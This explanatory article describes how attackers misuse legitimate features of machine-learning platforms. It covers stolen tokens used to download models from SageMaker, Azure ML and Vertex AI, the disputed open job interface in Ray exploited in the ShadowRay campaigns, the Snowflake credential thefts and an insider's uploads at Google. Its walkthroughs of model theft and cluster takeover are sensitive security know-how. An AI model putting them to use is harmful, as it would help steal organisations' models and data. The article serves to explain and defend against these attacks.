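# Attacks that use the legitimate features of machine-learning platforms

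## Machine-learning platforms, their users and their logs

An MLOps (machine learning operations) platform is a system on which an organisation prepares data and trains, stores, deploys and monitors machine-learning models. Suppose a data scientist at a bank uses one to download the bank's fraud-detection model every Monday so that she can test it on the past week's transactions. Her computer identifies her by sending an access token, a string of characters that the platform gave her when she signed in. If an attacker copies the token and sends the same request, the platform works normally and returns the same files, under the permission that the bank deliberately gave her.

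*Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* shows how someone with a data scientist's token for Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning could copy out the available models through the platform's ordinary programming interface. Hawkins and Thompson, who wrote the paper, work for X-Force Red, an IBM team that simulates attacks for clients, and their example is a red-team demonstration rather than a real incident.

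Feature misuse is the use of a platform function as its designers intended, but for a purpose the platform's owner would refuse. The bank cannot simply switch off downloads, because the scientist needs them. Its defence depends on whether it can tell the attacker's download from hers and, where it can't, how far it can limit what a stolen token reaches without getting in the way of her work. Both depend on what normally happens on such a platform, and on who or what does it.

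### One model from data lake to deployment

Hawkins and Thompson divide the life of a model into five phases: design (mostly collecting and cleaning data), building, testing, deployment and management. When the data behind a model goes out of date, the cycle starts again. In *Towards Secure MLOps*, Patel, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) trace MLOps to 2015 and describe it as a combination of machine learning's trial and error with the software industry's practice of building, testing and releasing code automatically. They list nineteen job roles for people who may work around an MLOps platform, including data engineers, network administrators, compliance officers and product managers. Many of these people need some access to the same data and models.

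The fraud model's data starts in the data lake, a large shared store of raw data. *MLHOps* (2023), a survey of machine-learning operations in healthcare, describes a raw data store as a staging area for unprocessed data. The bank's payment systems write transactions into the lake around the clock. Data engineers, or jobs they schedule, read the raw records, remove duplicates and write a clean dataset back. They may also compute features, the model's inputs, such as the number of payments made with a card in the past hour. These features go into a feature store. Training jobs read from it, and so does the live model when a payment comes in.

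The scientist does her own work in a notebook, a document in which she writes code, runs it a few lines at a time and sees the results beside it. The notebook reads data from the lake and code from a source code management system, a shared store that keeps every version of a program. Hawkins notes in *Becoming the trainer* that training code is typically kept in such a system. She saves her changes there and, once the code works on a sample, starts a training job.

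Her request for that job names a dataset, a program, a kind of machine and a place for the results. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs an MLOps platform called SageMaker, and AWS's *Model training* explains that SageMaker provisions the machines for the user. Each machine fetches a container image (a program packaged with the software it needs), reads the dataset, trains, and writes out a model. The job also writes its settings and scores to a metadata store so the scientist can compare runs. She does none of this reading and writing herself, and may be offline while it happens.

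The job leaves behind artifacts. An artifact is a stored product of machine-learning work, such as a dataset or a file of model weights, the numbers that a model has learned. Whoever has the weights and a description of the model's structure can run the model somewhere else. Hawkins describes artifact storage as the place for the output of every training run, so twenty attempts at the fraud model leave twenty sets of files, most of which nobody will open again. (The vocabulary is not settled. *An Analysis of MLOps Architectures* (2024), which compares the designs in 43 studies, uses "artifact repository" for a store of packaged containers and puts trained models in a "model repository".)

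People look for the one good attempt among the twenty in the model registry, a catalogue that records an organisation's models, their versions and the location of their files. The scientist, or a job acting for her, writes an entry for the best version. According to AWS's *Model Registration Deployment with Model Registry*, users can also trace a model's lineage there, manage its approval status and share it with others. Because the catalogue is separate from the files, her Monday download takes two kinds of read, first of the entry to find the files' location and then of the files themselves.

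Before release, a model normally has to pass a check that Patel and colleagues describe as a combination of automated performance tests and manual review. On SageMaker, a reviewer can record the decision by changing the model's approval status, and AWS's *Update deployment information (Studio)* describes this change as the way to trigger an automated deployment. A deployment program then reads the model's files and starts a service. The bank's payment systems send each transaction to the service and get a score back. Monitoring jobs read the scores, and a drop in accuracy can lead to retraining.

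An organisation can join all these steps, such as fetching code, training and deployment, into an automated pipeline that runs on a schedule, on request or after a change. People may then work on the fraud model only twice, when one edits the code and when a colleague approves the result.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

The platform applies two checks to every request to read, write or start something along this path. Authentication establishes which identity the request comes from, and authorisation determines whether that identity is allowed to make it. A credential is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of identity. The scientist signs in once, the platform issues a token, and her programs attach it to every later request.

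This common kind of token works for anyone who holds it. On the Monday of the theft, the platform therefore followed its own rules correctly when it authenticated the attacker as the scientist. After that, only authorisation limited what the attacker could do. Some credentials are scoped, meaning limited to certain actions, resources, times or network locations, but anyone who holds one can still use it within those limits.

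Administrators usually grant permissions through roles. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Programs need roles too, but a training job that runs overnight has nobody to type a password for it, so the platform gives it a workload identity, which belongs to a program or job instead of a person.

SageMaker uses execution roles as its form of workload identity. According to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, SageMaker operates on other AWS services through these roles. A role can apply to one user's profile, a workspace, or a whole domain, which is the administrative unit that contains users and workspaces. Code that the scientist runs in her private workspaces uses the role in her profile. Shared workspaces use a common default role, so colleagues working in one access the bank's data under the same role. When an administrator edits a role,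 the permissions change for everything that uses it.

To start a job, the scientist names the role it will run under. AWS calls this passing the role, and it requires a separate permission. The job then has that role's permissions, which may be wider or narrower than hers. In the arrangement that AWS's *Permissions* describes, the notebook's role can read stored data and start processing, training and tuning jobs, and it passes each of them a separate job role. AWS also documents a simpler arrangement, in which the notebook passes its own role to the jobs. The sample policy for that arrangement allows every SageMaker operation and lets the role read, write and delete stored files in any location, unless the administrator limits file access to named locations.

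A plain training job needs much less than that. Its sample policy covers listing and reading storage, writing results, fetching the container image, and recording logs and performance figures. Ready-made policies tend to grant more because they have to suit every customer. The one AWS provides for job roles also covers publishing models and calling other functions. AWS describes the permissions in its general SageMaker policy as "fairly broad". That policy lets its holder list the contents of every storage location in the account, but open only files whose own name or location name contains "SageMaker" or the name of one other AWS product.

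### Administrative actions and file access

Some requests are administrative actions, which change the platform's set-up. Examples are creating a notebook, editing a role, deleting a storage location or defining a new training job. Other requests read or write what the platform stores, as when a job reads a transaction file, a scientist downloads a model or a training run saves its weights. Reads and writes are far more numerous, because a training job created by one administrative action may read a hundred thousand files.

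Viewing the set-up falls between changing it and reading the data. When the scientist browses the registry to see which versions of the fraud model exist, she changes nothing and has not yet opened a model file. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* distinguishes permissions to read configuration and descriptive information from permissions to read the data, but groups both under data access. The scientist's Monday routine includes one read of each kind and no administrative change.

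### What a normal week looks like

Ordinary traffic on a machine-learning platform would alarm people who know office systems but not machine learning. AWS's *Setting up training jobs to access datasets* explains that a SageMaker training job by default copies the entire dataset to its own machine before training starts. If the user chooses streaming instead, the job pulls in files as the program gets to them, which spreads the same reading over hours. AWS also offers incremental training, in which a job loads an existing model and updates it with an expanded dataset, so a program that reads a complete fraud model may just be improving it.

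Training jobs often read the same data many times. Training usually takes several epochs, or passes through the dataset, and a streaming job can fetch the data again for each pass, as AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker Provides Training Information* describes. Tuning, the search for good settings such as how fast a model should adjust its weights, adds more reads. AWS's *Automatic model tuning with SageMaker AI* describes a service that runs many training jobs on one dataset, trying values within ranges the user specifies, and picks the values that give the best model. If the scientist asks for fifty combinations on a Friday evening, fifty jobs will read the bank's transaction history over the weekend.

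On a machine-learning platform, an unfamiliar machine that reads a whole dataset and disappears an hour later is usually normal, because the platform sets up machines for a job and normally releases them afterwards. To save money, a user can choose Spot instances, which are spare machines that the provider may take back at any moment. The job then pauses, gets a replacement machine and resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Not every job brings a new machine, since AWS also lets users keep machines in a "warm pool" for the next job.

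Those machines also fetch software from outside. A scientist lists the packages her program needs in a text file beside the code. ModelArts, the platform of the Chinese company Huawei, installs the listed packages just before the training program runs, according to Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Create a Training Job That References a Third-Party Dependency*. Such packages commonly come from public collections on the internet. So, at the scientist's request, a machine with access to the bank's transactions may well connect to an outside site and run code that nobody at the bank wrote.

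Much of the work on these platforms runs unattended. A tuning job starts training jobs, and a pipeline starts a processing job, waits for it to finish, and starts the next step under another role. According to Hawkins, automation commonly pulls updated code from the source store and runs it. A small correction to that code can therefore start a day of computing. The request that reads the data then comes from a job that another job started, several steps removed from the person who edited the code.

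### Audit logs

An audit log is the platform's record of requests, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says it helps answer "who did what, where, and when?" Google Cloud records administrative changes, and customers cannot turn this off. Except in BigQuery, its service for analysing large tables, it does not record reads and writes of data unless the customer asks for it, because the volume can be very large. Similarly, AWS's *WKLD.07* explains that its default log covers the creation, modification and deletion of resources. Reads and writes of individual stored files are left out unless the customer switches on object-level logging. AWS charges extra for recording these events, which its *Logging data events* describes as often high in volume, and a training job that streams its data can add to the bill. If the bank keeps its models on either service and has never switched on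 object-level logging, that audit log has no entry for the reading of the model's files on any Monday, whether the scientist or the attacker read them.

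## Misusing a feature and exploiting a vulnerability

If somebody used a stolen token to copy the bank's fraud model, there is no flaw to patch, though the security team will probably start by looking for one when the bank learns of the copying.

An action is feature misuse if the software behaved as its makers specified, the platform authorised the request, and the platform's owner would have refused the purpose. The data scientist's own Monday download meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the bank wants her to have the model.

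No platform can apply the third test by itself. A request includes an identity and an action but not a reason, so a person has to establish the reason afterwards, or a detector has to infer the likely reason from circumstances such as the time of day and the size of the download.

### Neighbouring kinds of attack

A software vulnerability is a fault that lets someone do what the software should have prevented, so exploiting one fails the first test. Publicly reported vulnerabilities get a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has a page on each.

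MLflow, an open-source platform for machine-learning work, had a plain vulnerability in the function that tests its webhooks, which are automatic messages to other systems. NVD's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026) says that the function checked the original address but not the addresses it was redirected to, so an attacker without credentials could reach internal services and read their responses. The developers fixed this in version 3.15.0. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August 2026.

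A misconfiguration is a setting that allows more than the owner intended. Suppose an administrator at the bank makes a storage location public by mistake, and a stranger downloads the model from it. The download passes all three tests, so it is feature misuse, made possible by a misconfiguration. The bank can make the location private without losing anything it needs, whereas it does need the scientist to have the right to download.

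Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those granted to the credential being used. Some attackers do this by exploiting a bug in the permission check, which is a vulnerability. But an attacker can also escalate privileges solely by misusing documented features. If a stolen credential allows its holder to start a training job under a broader role, the attacker can have the job read files that the credential itself cannot open.

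Insider misuse is defined by who acts. If the scientist copies the fraud model for her next employer, she passes the same three tests as the thief who used her token. She may also be harder to catch, since she works from her usual computer at her usual hours.

Attacks that use a platform's legitimate features most closely resemble "living off the land", which means attacking with tools already on a system. The US National Security Agency's press release *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) contrasts this with bringing in malicious code. It accompanied joint guidance, *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, which CISA wrote with partners including the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand. In its published text, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) warns that groups backed by the Chinese and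 Russian states use such techniques to stay inside critical infrastructure. The text draws partly on an investigation of intruders who had kept long-term access to a victim's systems. Industrial Cyber's *Transnational cybersecurity agencies publish joint guidance on identifying, mitigating living-off-the-land techniques* notes that the guidance lists weaknesses that make it hard for administrators to tell this activity from legitimate behaviour, even in organisations with more mature security.

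Feature misuse has the same problem, and most living-off-the-land attacks would pass the three tests if "platform" meant an operating system. The two differ in where the tools are. An intruder who lives off the land runs programs on the victim's own machines, where security software can detect when they start. Somebody can download a model through a cloud platform's interface from a laptop at home, in which case the platform holds any record of the download.

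Model extraction by queries is less closely related. Someone who can send transactions to the fraud model and read the scores can collect thousands of examples and train a second model to give similar scores. Read literally, the three tests fit this too, because the scoring service answers as designed and the bank would object. It still makes sense to treat extraction as a separate attack. The attacker never opens a file of weights, so limits on file access don't stop it. The result is an imitation, whose quality depends on how many queries the bank allows and how much each answer reveals. The attacker needs only permission to query, which a bank might give to outside customers who have no account on its MLOps platform.

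### Is Ray's open job interface a flaw?

Ray is harder to classify under this definition. It is an open-source framework that runs a program across a cluster of machines, and organisations use it to train and run models. Its job interface accepts a program over the network and runs it. Until late 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who sent the program, and on many clusters it still does not check by default.

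Bishop Fox, a security-testing company, reported the missing check to Anyscale, Ray's developer. TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* quotes Bishop Fox's Berenice Flores Garcia warning that unauthorised people could submit and delete jobs, retrieve sensitive information and run commands. They might also obtain the cluster's cloud credentials. The issue was recorded as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

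Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) responds to researchers' reports of five flaws in Ray. Anyscale had already fixed four, but it did not consider the fifth, missing authentication, "a vulnerability, or even a bug". The company argues that because Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit, its security boundary must be outside the cluster, in the network that controls which machines can reach it. Ray is designed to let anyone inside that boundary run code by submitting it as a job, so a bug that lets them run the same code gives them no new ability.

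Anyscale had also considered adding authentication but held back because it feared users would rely on it and neglect the network around the cluster. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of defence.

The reply came from Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running programs. Oligo had found attackers using the interface and named the problem ShadowRay. Its researchers do not really dispute how Ray works. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe the behaviour as a design feature that is safe in a trusted environment, and write that the attackers used Ray's features as designed. They object to the result. Users often put Ray on the internet despite the warnings, and because Anyscale disputes the flaw, no patch removes it. An organisation can therefore run an up-to-date version and still be open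 to attack.

Both companies have a commercial interest here. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, and Anyscale sells a hosted version of Ray. Anyscale told TechTarget that customers of its hosted version were not affected.

Anyscale is right about the first test, since Ray behaved as specified. The third is also clear, because no owner would have agreed to what the attackers did. The dispute is about the second, whether the platform authorised the request. According to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), Anyscale holds that every machine inside the network boundary is in effect authorised to submit work. On that view, a company that leaves its cluster open to the internet has authorised anyone online to submit work to it.

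The bank authorized its data scientist to download models, but a company with an open Ray cluster never decided to let strangers run programs on it. ShadowRay is probably best described as feature misuse that a misconfiguration made possible. By default, Ray accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it, and the owner's mistake was to leave the cluster open to strangers. The researchers have the stronger argument about that default, because accepting every caller makes the mistake easy.

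The dispute remains unresolved in the official records. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) is labeled "Disputed" and gives Anyscale's position next to the description of the flaw. When Ray added an authentication check in November 2025, the security company VulnCheck issued a second number, CVE-2025-34351, because the check was off by default. VulnCheck classed this as an insecure default and scored its severity at 9.3.

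VulnCheck withdrew that number six days later, on 2 December. According to NVD, it did so under the CVE programme's dispute policy and at the request of MITRE, the non-profit organisation that helps to run the programme. The reasons given were that the report did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and that it conflicted with the older number. The older number, which covers a very similar account of Ray's open interface, is still listed as disputed. The decision gives a lot of weight to the vendor's description of its own product, but because it rests partly on duplication, it is not a ruling that Bishop Fox was wrong.

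### The two ShadowRay campaigns

Both campaigns were real attacks rather than demonstrations, although most of the detail comes from Oligo alone. In March 2024 its researchers reported that attackers had been using the open interface for seven months against organisations in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other fields. The attackers submitted jobs that mined cryptocurrency on the victims' processors. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers also stole secrets and copied data from live workloads. The first miner Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024, but TechTarget reports that the network address involved had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023. The break-in may therefore have started before anyone published the problem.

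The number of victims is unclear. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, but told TechTarget that it had seen around 500 exposed network addresses, which could belong to hundreds of organisations. The figures may differ because many machines in a cluster can share one address. Anyscale said that none of its customers had reported related malicious activity, but this is weak evidence about people who run the free version of Ray on their own machines.

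In early November 2025, Oligo found different attackers using the same interface. They first sent tiny jobs to Ray servers across the internet. Each job contacted a service that the attackers were watching, which showed them which servers would run their jobs. They then sent larger jobs. To spread within a cluster, they had Ray's own scheduler, which assigns work to machines, place a job on every machine. Ordinary users routinely make this kind of request.

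Each victim's Ray dashboard kept a record of the jobs, including error messages. Lumelsky and Elbaz learned much of what they know from these records. The attackers also read the error messages to find out why a job had failed, then sent a corrected one.

Feature misuse explains how these attackers got in and spread, but much of what they did next was typical of conventional malware. They installed mining software under misleading names, and at first used only about 60% of a cluster's processors to avoid attention. They also hid their use of graphics processors from Ray's dashboard. They took database passwords from the settings of running jobs, and used captured clusters to attack websites and find more Ray servers. Security software has a fair chance of recognising a disguised mining program, but an attacker who wanted only to copy a model would not have needed to install one.

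Through one server, attackers could have copied 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, several years of a company's work. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe model theft as a possibility and do not report a confirmed case, but they do document the theft of computing time. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines, which they value at $3 million to $4 million a year.

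The campaign also continued despite several attempts to stop it. The attackers distributed their software from an account on GitLab, a site for sharing code, until GitLab removed the account on 5 November after a report from Oligo. By 10 November they had moved to GitHub, a similar site. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours. Closing these accounts interrupted the distribution of the software but left the victims' job interfaces open.

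Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. The count comes from Shodan, a search engine for machines reachable from the internet, and only "a portion" of those servers were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The article gives no total for compromised machines. Its growth figures are also inconsistent, because it puts the number of exposed servers in 2024 at a few thousand but also reports a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier figure above 20,000.

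### Ray's token check

Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, added the authentication that Anyscale had promised in 2023. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) explains that all parts of a cluster share one token and that the cluster drops any request without it. Users had to turn the feature on, although the announcement called it "opt-out", which suggests that it was on by default. Anyscale still described it as opt-in in August 2026.

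Ray began to change this default in version 2.59, which turned the check on for some clusters that run on a single machine. The download statistics page *ray* on pepy.tech dates that version to 2 October 2026. According to Ray's documentation, a script that starts a new local cluster creates a token automatically, but an administrator who starts a cluster's main machine by hand gets the check only if a token is already available. Otherwise, Ray prints a warning and starts without authentication.

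Version 2.61 closes this gap by requiring a token on every cluster unless the owner turns the check off, according to Ray's development documentation. A main machine without a token will not start. But in late November 2026, the newest release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was 2.60.1. An administrator who installed Ray then could still set up a large cluster with no authentication and see only a warning.

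Old versions will also remain in use for some time. When 2.59.0 was the newest release, the most downloaded version over the previous quarter was 2.56.1, with 14% of downloads, according to pepy.tech. Those figures include automated downloads, so they are only a rough guide to what organisations run.

A token would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers from submitting their first job, unless they had stolen it, but it offers little protection beyond that. Everyone who uses the cluster shares the same token, which never expires. Ray stores it in a plain text file by default and sends it in readable form if the connection is not encrypted. Anyone who copies the file can submit jobs as the cluster's users do, and because the token is shared, it does not identify who sent a job. Ray, like the bank's platform, has then received a valid credential, so the argument about authorisation no longer applies.

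### What the label decides

Anyscale does accept some reports about the same job interface. Developers often run Ray on a laptop, and Ray rejected requests that appeared to come from a browser, to stop web pages from sending it jobs. Researchers found that a malicious page could get past this check in Firefox and Safari and run commands on the developer's machine. As in ShadowRay, a stranger's code runs as a Ray job. But this request broke a rule that Ray failed to enforce, so the attack fails the first test and exploits a vulnerability.

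As a result, owners got very different help. Anyscale fixed the browser flaw, CVE-2025-62593, in version 2.52.0. CISA listed it as exploited on 17 August 2026 and gave federal civilian agencies three days to address it. According to Saglam, affected users only have to upgrade. Owners can check the version number to see whether they have the fix.

CVE-2023-48022 has no such version, which also causes trouble for vulnerability scanners, programs that compare installed software with lists of known flaws. NVD's description names versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. A scanner that looks only for those two will miss a newer cluster that is just as open, and one that flags every version will flag clusters behind a sound firewall. To avoid both errors, a scanner would have to check how each cluster is set up and who can reach it. The withdrawn CVE-2025-34351 is even less useful to scanners, because NVD leaves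 rejected numbers out of its search results by default.

People who run Ray can expect advice on configuration. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend firewall rules and, for people who need remote access to the dashboard, an intermediate server that checks who they are. After the first campaign, Anyscale released a tool that tests whether a cluster is accidentally exposed. Red Hat goes further, and its machine-learning platform, OpenShift AI, enforces a controlled network around Ray clusters by default. Without a supplier like that, whoever runs the cluster has to secure it and may not know that they need to.

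Even a perfect configuration would not solve the bank's problem, because the thief uses a permission that was granted on purpose. No CVE number covers the theft, and a scanner would find nothing wrong. There is no patch to install, but the bank can remove permissions that the scientist does not need, shorten the life of her token and monitor how people use the access that remains.

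## Taking models and data with ordinary read access

To steal the fraud model with the scientist's token, an attacker needs only what she needs every Monday, permission to read. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The valuable thing on the platform is a stored file.
2. Routine work requires permission to read that file.
3. Attackers can steal a credential that has this permission.

If all three premises are true, the attacker needs no further privilege on the platform to steal the file. This also assumes that the platform accepts the credential from the attacker's location and lets the file leave, which the premises don't state. A bank that accepted the scientist's token only from her office computer could block this theft even if all three premises were true.

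For models, the evidence for the argument comes from red-team demonstrations, while the best-documented real thefts through permitted access involved customer records and engineering documents.

### What a stolen file is worth

Hawkins lists several uses for a stolen model. A competitor can adapt it and save the cost of training one, and an attacker can search its files for passwords left in them. A fraudster could run the bank's model at home and keep adjusting a payment until it got a low score, and none of those trial payments would appear in the bank's records. Stolen training data can also be sold. Hawkins and Thompson point out that it can contain personal or medical details, which a criminal can threaten to publish unless the owner pays.

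A thief may need more than the model file. A rival bank would have to build systems to compute the fraud model's features, and keep retraining the model as fraud changed. Customer records need much less upkeep, which may be one reason real thieves have mostly gone after data.

### Five demonstrations by IBM

IBM's X-Force Red demonstrated thefts on five platforms in two 2025 studies. Each scenario starts with an assumption about how the attacker gets a credential.

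| Platform | How the attacker gets the credential | What the attacker copies |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | Tricks a data scientist into approving a sign-in, and receives her access token | Any model available to her |
| BigML | Finds a key in public source code | Private datasets |
| Vertex AI (Google Cloud) | Gets into the corporate network by phishing, gains higher privileges there, and takes a token from an engineer's workstation | Any model the engineer can reach |
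| SageMaker | Finds AWS keys in a company's public code | The files of a registered model |
| MLflow | Gets into the corporate network by phishing, gains higher privileges there, takes a data scientist's Azure credentials, and finds MLflow credentials in her notebook | The files of a registered model |

The Azure scenario uses device code phishing. Microsoft lets people sign in on a device without a keyboard by typing a short code on another device. The attacker starts such a sign-in and persuades the data scientist to enter the code. She also completes any second check, such as a prompt on her phone, and the attacker gets the token.

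From there, the five thefts look much alike. The attacker confirms that the credential works, lists the available models or datasets, and downloads what looks useful, as a new member of the bank's team might also do.

The SageMaker scenario is the most exact about permissions. The stolen keys carry two of AWS's ready-made policies. Read-only access to SageMaker lets the attacker find a model's entry, and read-only access to S3, AWS's storage service, lets the attacker open the files. Hawkins calls these the minimum privileges required, but the true minimum is probably lower. The S3 policy covers every storage location in the account, and a policy covering only the fraud model would be enough to steal it. Other scenarios in the same study need more than read access. Replacing a model requires permission to write files, and planting a script in a notebook requires full access to SageMaker.

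Many ordinary identities, such as the notebook role in AWS's simpler arrangement, have at least this much read access. But the bank's payment systems need only the scores, and a compliance officer may never need to open a file of weights. The premise about routine work is therefore true of only some identities. The more identities the bank allows to read the model, the more credentials a thief could use to take it.

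Vertex AI is a partial exception to the claim that read access is enough to take a model. In that demonstration, the attacker first exports the model to a storage location that the stolen token can access, then downloads the copy. This requires permission to start an export and somewhere to store the copy. An engineer who exports models for her own work would have both.

### Where the attacker does gain privileges

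In the Vertex AI and MLflow scenarios, the attacker escalates privileges before reaching the machine-learning platform. The attacker first gets into the corporate network through phishing, then gains higher privileges through Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and computers. Those privileges give the attacker access to the workstation of an engineer or data scientist. Once on the platform, the attacker can steal models and data without further escalation. A bank that monitors its office network well has several chances to notice the attack before the attacker opens a model.

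The MLflow scenario fits the claim even less well. The attacker uses the credentials from the workstation to access Azure, where the data scientist keeps a notebook that contains her MLflow credentials in plain text. The attacker reads the notebook and signs in to MLflow. Strictly, this is privilege escalation too, because the Azure credentials gave no rights on MLflow. The attacker exploits no bug and gains only access that the scientist already had, but the theft would fail if she had stored the MLflow credentials more safely.

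The Azure, BigML and SageMaker scenarios involve no escalation, but they work only if a phishing message fools somebody who works with models or a programmer has published a key that still works.

None of the five is a confirmed attack. Hawkins writes that he and his colleagues have carried out the scenarios in the second study, including the SageMaker and MLflow thefts, for clients. This makes the scenarios more convincing than a laboratory exercise, because a client's network has real users who make mistakes. The scenarios are still poor evidence of how often such attacks would succeed, since researchers tend to write up the routes that worked, and X-Force Red sells this kind of testing. Hawkins and Thompson also released a free tool that automates the listing and downloading, so an attacker who uses it hardly needs to know how each platform's interface works.

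### How attackers get credentials

Investigations of real break-ins provide strong evidence that attackers can steal credentials. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates intrusions for its clients. Its *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) attributes 16% of the 2024 intrusions with a known starting point to stolen credentials, up from 10% the year before. Exploits were the most common way in, at 33%, and email phishing accounted for 14%. Mandiant could not establish how the attacker got in for about a third of all intrusions.

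Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure, stating that identity compromise "underpinned 83% of compromises". This category appears broader than Mandiant's, because the report discusses stolen access tokens and phone calls that trick staff under the same heading. The report also focuses on cloud services, where an outsider may need only a login to reach the data.

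One of Mandiant's cases closely resembles the SageMaker demonstration. An intruder in a company's own network found cloud access keys stored in plain text and used them to copy data from the company's cloud storage to another storage location on the same cloud platform. Staying on the same platform helped the copying blend in with legitimate activity in the logs. Mandiant does not name the company or say whether the data included models. If the bank kept its fraud model in storage that such keys could open, the intruder could have copied it the same way.

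Some attackers get their credentials by being hired. Insiders accounted for 5% of the intrusions for which Mandiant knew the starting point, mainly because of a surge in North Korean IT workers who applied for jobs under false identities. Apart from the fraud needed to get the job, Mandiant found direct malicious activity in fewer than five of its 2024 investigations. But in at least two cases, an employer exposed a worker, who then demanded money in return for not publishing confidential data.

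### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake runs a cloud service in which companies store and analyse data, much as the bank does in its data lake. In confirmed attacks from April 2024, a group that Mandiant calls UNC5537 used stolen usernames and passwords to sign in to the accounts of many Snowflake customers. It copied their data, tried to extort many of them, and offered data for sale. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a Mandiant executive as saying that the group accessed more than 100 customers' accounts. The often repeated figure of 165 organisations is less certain because it covers those "potentially exposed" (CyberScoop, *As many as 165 companies ‘potentially exposed’ in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*).

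Most of the passwords came from infostealers, malicious programs that collect the logins saved on a computer. Mandiant found that several of the infections were on contractors' computers that people also used to play games and download pirated software. A contractor often works for several companies, so one infected computer can expose all of them. Criminals trade the collected logins and can search them by account type, so a thief could look specifically for users of a machine-learning platform.

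The logins also stay useful for a long time. The oldest one the group used came from an infection in November 2020, more than three years before the thefts. According to Mandiant's analysis, quoted by TechTarget, at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had a history of exposed credentials.

Nobody has shown that a fault in Snowflake's software played a part. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* quotes Mandiant as saying it had found no evidence that the access came from a breach of Snowflake's corporate systems. The thieves needed Snowflake to accept a password from anywhere. CyberScoop reports that the accounts they targeted had no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and that the customers had not restricted sign-ins to trusted locations.

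Mandiant's summary mentions no privilege escalation inside Snowflake between the sign-in and the theft. It is too brief to rule out escalation in every case, but it fits the argument that a login with permission to read data is enough to steal it.

The earliest evidence of the campaign dates from 14 April. Mandiant obtained intelligence about stolen database records that month and later traced them to one customer's Snowflake account, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reports. Mandiant began its inquiry on 19 April, according to CyberScoop's timeline, but took until 14 May to identify several victims. On 24 May, a user of a Russian-language crime forum offered what he said was data on 30 million customers of the bank Santander. Snowflake disclosed the attacks on 30 May and said it had first become aware of them on 23 May. That date is hard to reconcile with CyberScoop's report that Snowflake and Mandiant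 notified law enforcement on 22 May.

The theft of customer records from AT&T, the American telephone company, continued for about six days after the company learned of it and began to respond. The thieves took call and text records for about 110 million people, nearly all of AT&T's customers, from a database protected only by a username and password, according to Krebs on Security (2024). JD Supra quotes AT&T's filing with the US financial regulator, which says the company learned on 19 April that someone claimed to have copied its call logs. SecurityWeek's *AT&T Data Breach* dates the theft to between 14 and 25 April, which means AT&T found out five days after it began.

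At least one victim may have spotted the intrusion itself. Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, told the regulator that on 20 May it had noticed unauthorised activity in a cloud database.

### Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics processors run machine-learning jobs efficiently. His job gave him access to confidential information about the company's data centres and the models that ran in them, so he did not need to steal a credential to read it.

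The US Department of Justice's first indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleges that Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. In February 2025, the department announced a new indictment that raised the number to more than 1,000. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

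The trade secrets covered Google's chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them to train large models, but not the weights of any model. For a company that wants to train its own models, such documents may be worth more than one finished model. An organisation's most valuable files may therefore include documents outside its model registry that many engineers have good reason to read.

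Google had much stronger defences than the Snowflake customers. It limited access to the most sensitive documents to staff who needed them for their work, required a second proof of identity, and logged transfers to file-sharing services. It also compared where employees scanned their badges with where their computers connected from. The US Department of Justice alleges that Ding copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and uploaded it as PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, so Ding appeared to be working there.

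Google did not discover the first of these uploads for 19 months. On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected this within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. According to the indictment, Google only then searched the history of his network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

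Google therefore had a record of the uploads all along but no reason to look at Ding. The December uploads are a partial exception, since Google caught them before it knew about the start-up. The indictment does not explain why Google noticed these uploads and not the earlier ones.

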